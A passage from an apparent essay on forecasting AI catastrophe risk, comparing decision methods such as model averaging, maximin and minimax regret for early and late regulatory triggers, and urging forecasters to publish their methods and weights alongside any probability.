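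The trigger example partly supports them. Suppose preparation adds 1 point of loss and shortens any lag by six months. The late trigger's total losses become 13.9, 20.6 and 32.4. It then beats both original policies on average, in the worst case and on regret, so the methods no longer disagree. This would hold as long as preparation added less than about 9 points.

The benefit depends on the government acting as soon as it would have without the preparation. Winter and Bullock would regulate when "it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but people may not agree that it is clear until quite late. If waiting for clarity moves the trigger from month 18 to month 24, the delay cancels the six months saved. Where there was no lag to shorten, the same delay raises the risk from 12.9 to 19.6 percent.

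Adaptive rules have a similar weakness, since a review may not lead to a revision. Winter and Bullock argue against early rules because regulation tends to be hard to change once it exists, but that is also a reason not to rely on later corrections. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) describes how civil society groups resisted reopening the EU's AI Act because they saw it as a victory they might lose. A forecaster who models an adaptive rule should therefore give each update its own lag and some chance of never happening.

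### What to report as the headline

Each method supports a different kind of statement about the late trigger.

| Method | What a forecaster can report |
| --- | --- |
| Model averaging | A 31.4 percent probability of catastrophe, given equal weights |
| Maximin | At most 50 percent, for lags up to 18 months |
| Minimax regret | No probability; at most 3.6 points worse than the early trigger, counting its cost |
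| Robust decision making | Below 25 percent if the lag is under about 9 months and the response removes 90 percent of the hazard |

Stating a single p(doom) requires averaging over the possible responses, which means giving each one a weight. For the early trigger, this average is 20.1 percent. The figure of 35.1 used to compare the policies includes a penalty for acting early, so it isn't a probability.

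Manski would rather researchers report a range than a precise number that rests on assumptions they can't defend. With no weights, the range for the late trigger is 12.9 to 50 percent. If a forecaster is confident only that the 18-month lag has at most a 25 percent chance, the upper end falls to 36 percent.

Whichever statement a forecaster chooses, they should publish the method with the number. *Evidence-First Regulation* suggests that regulators publish a table of the value judgements behind their calculations. Forecasters could similarly list the responses they considered and the weight they gave each. Without that list, a reader who sees "50 percent" could easily mistake a worst case for a forecast, an error of almost 19 percentage points in this example.
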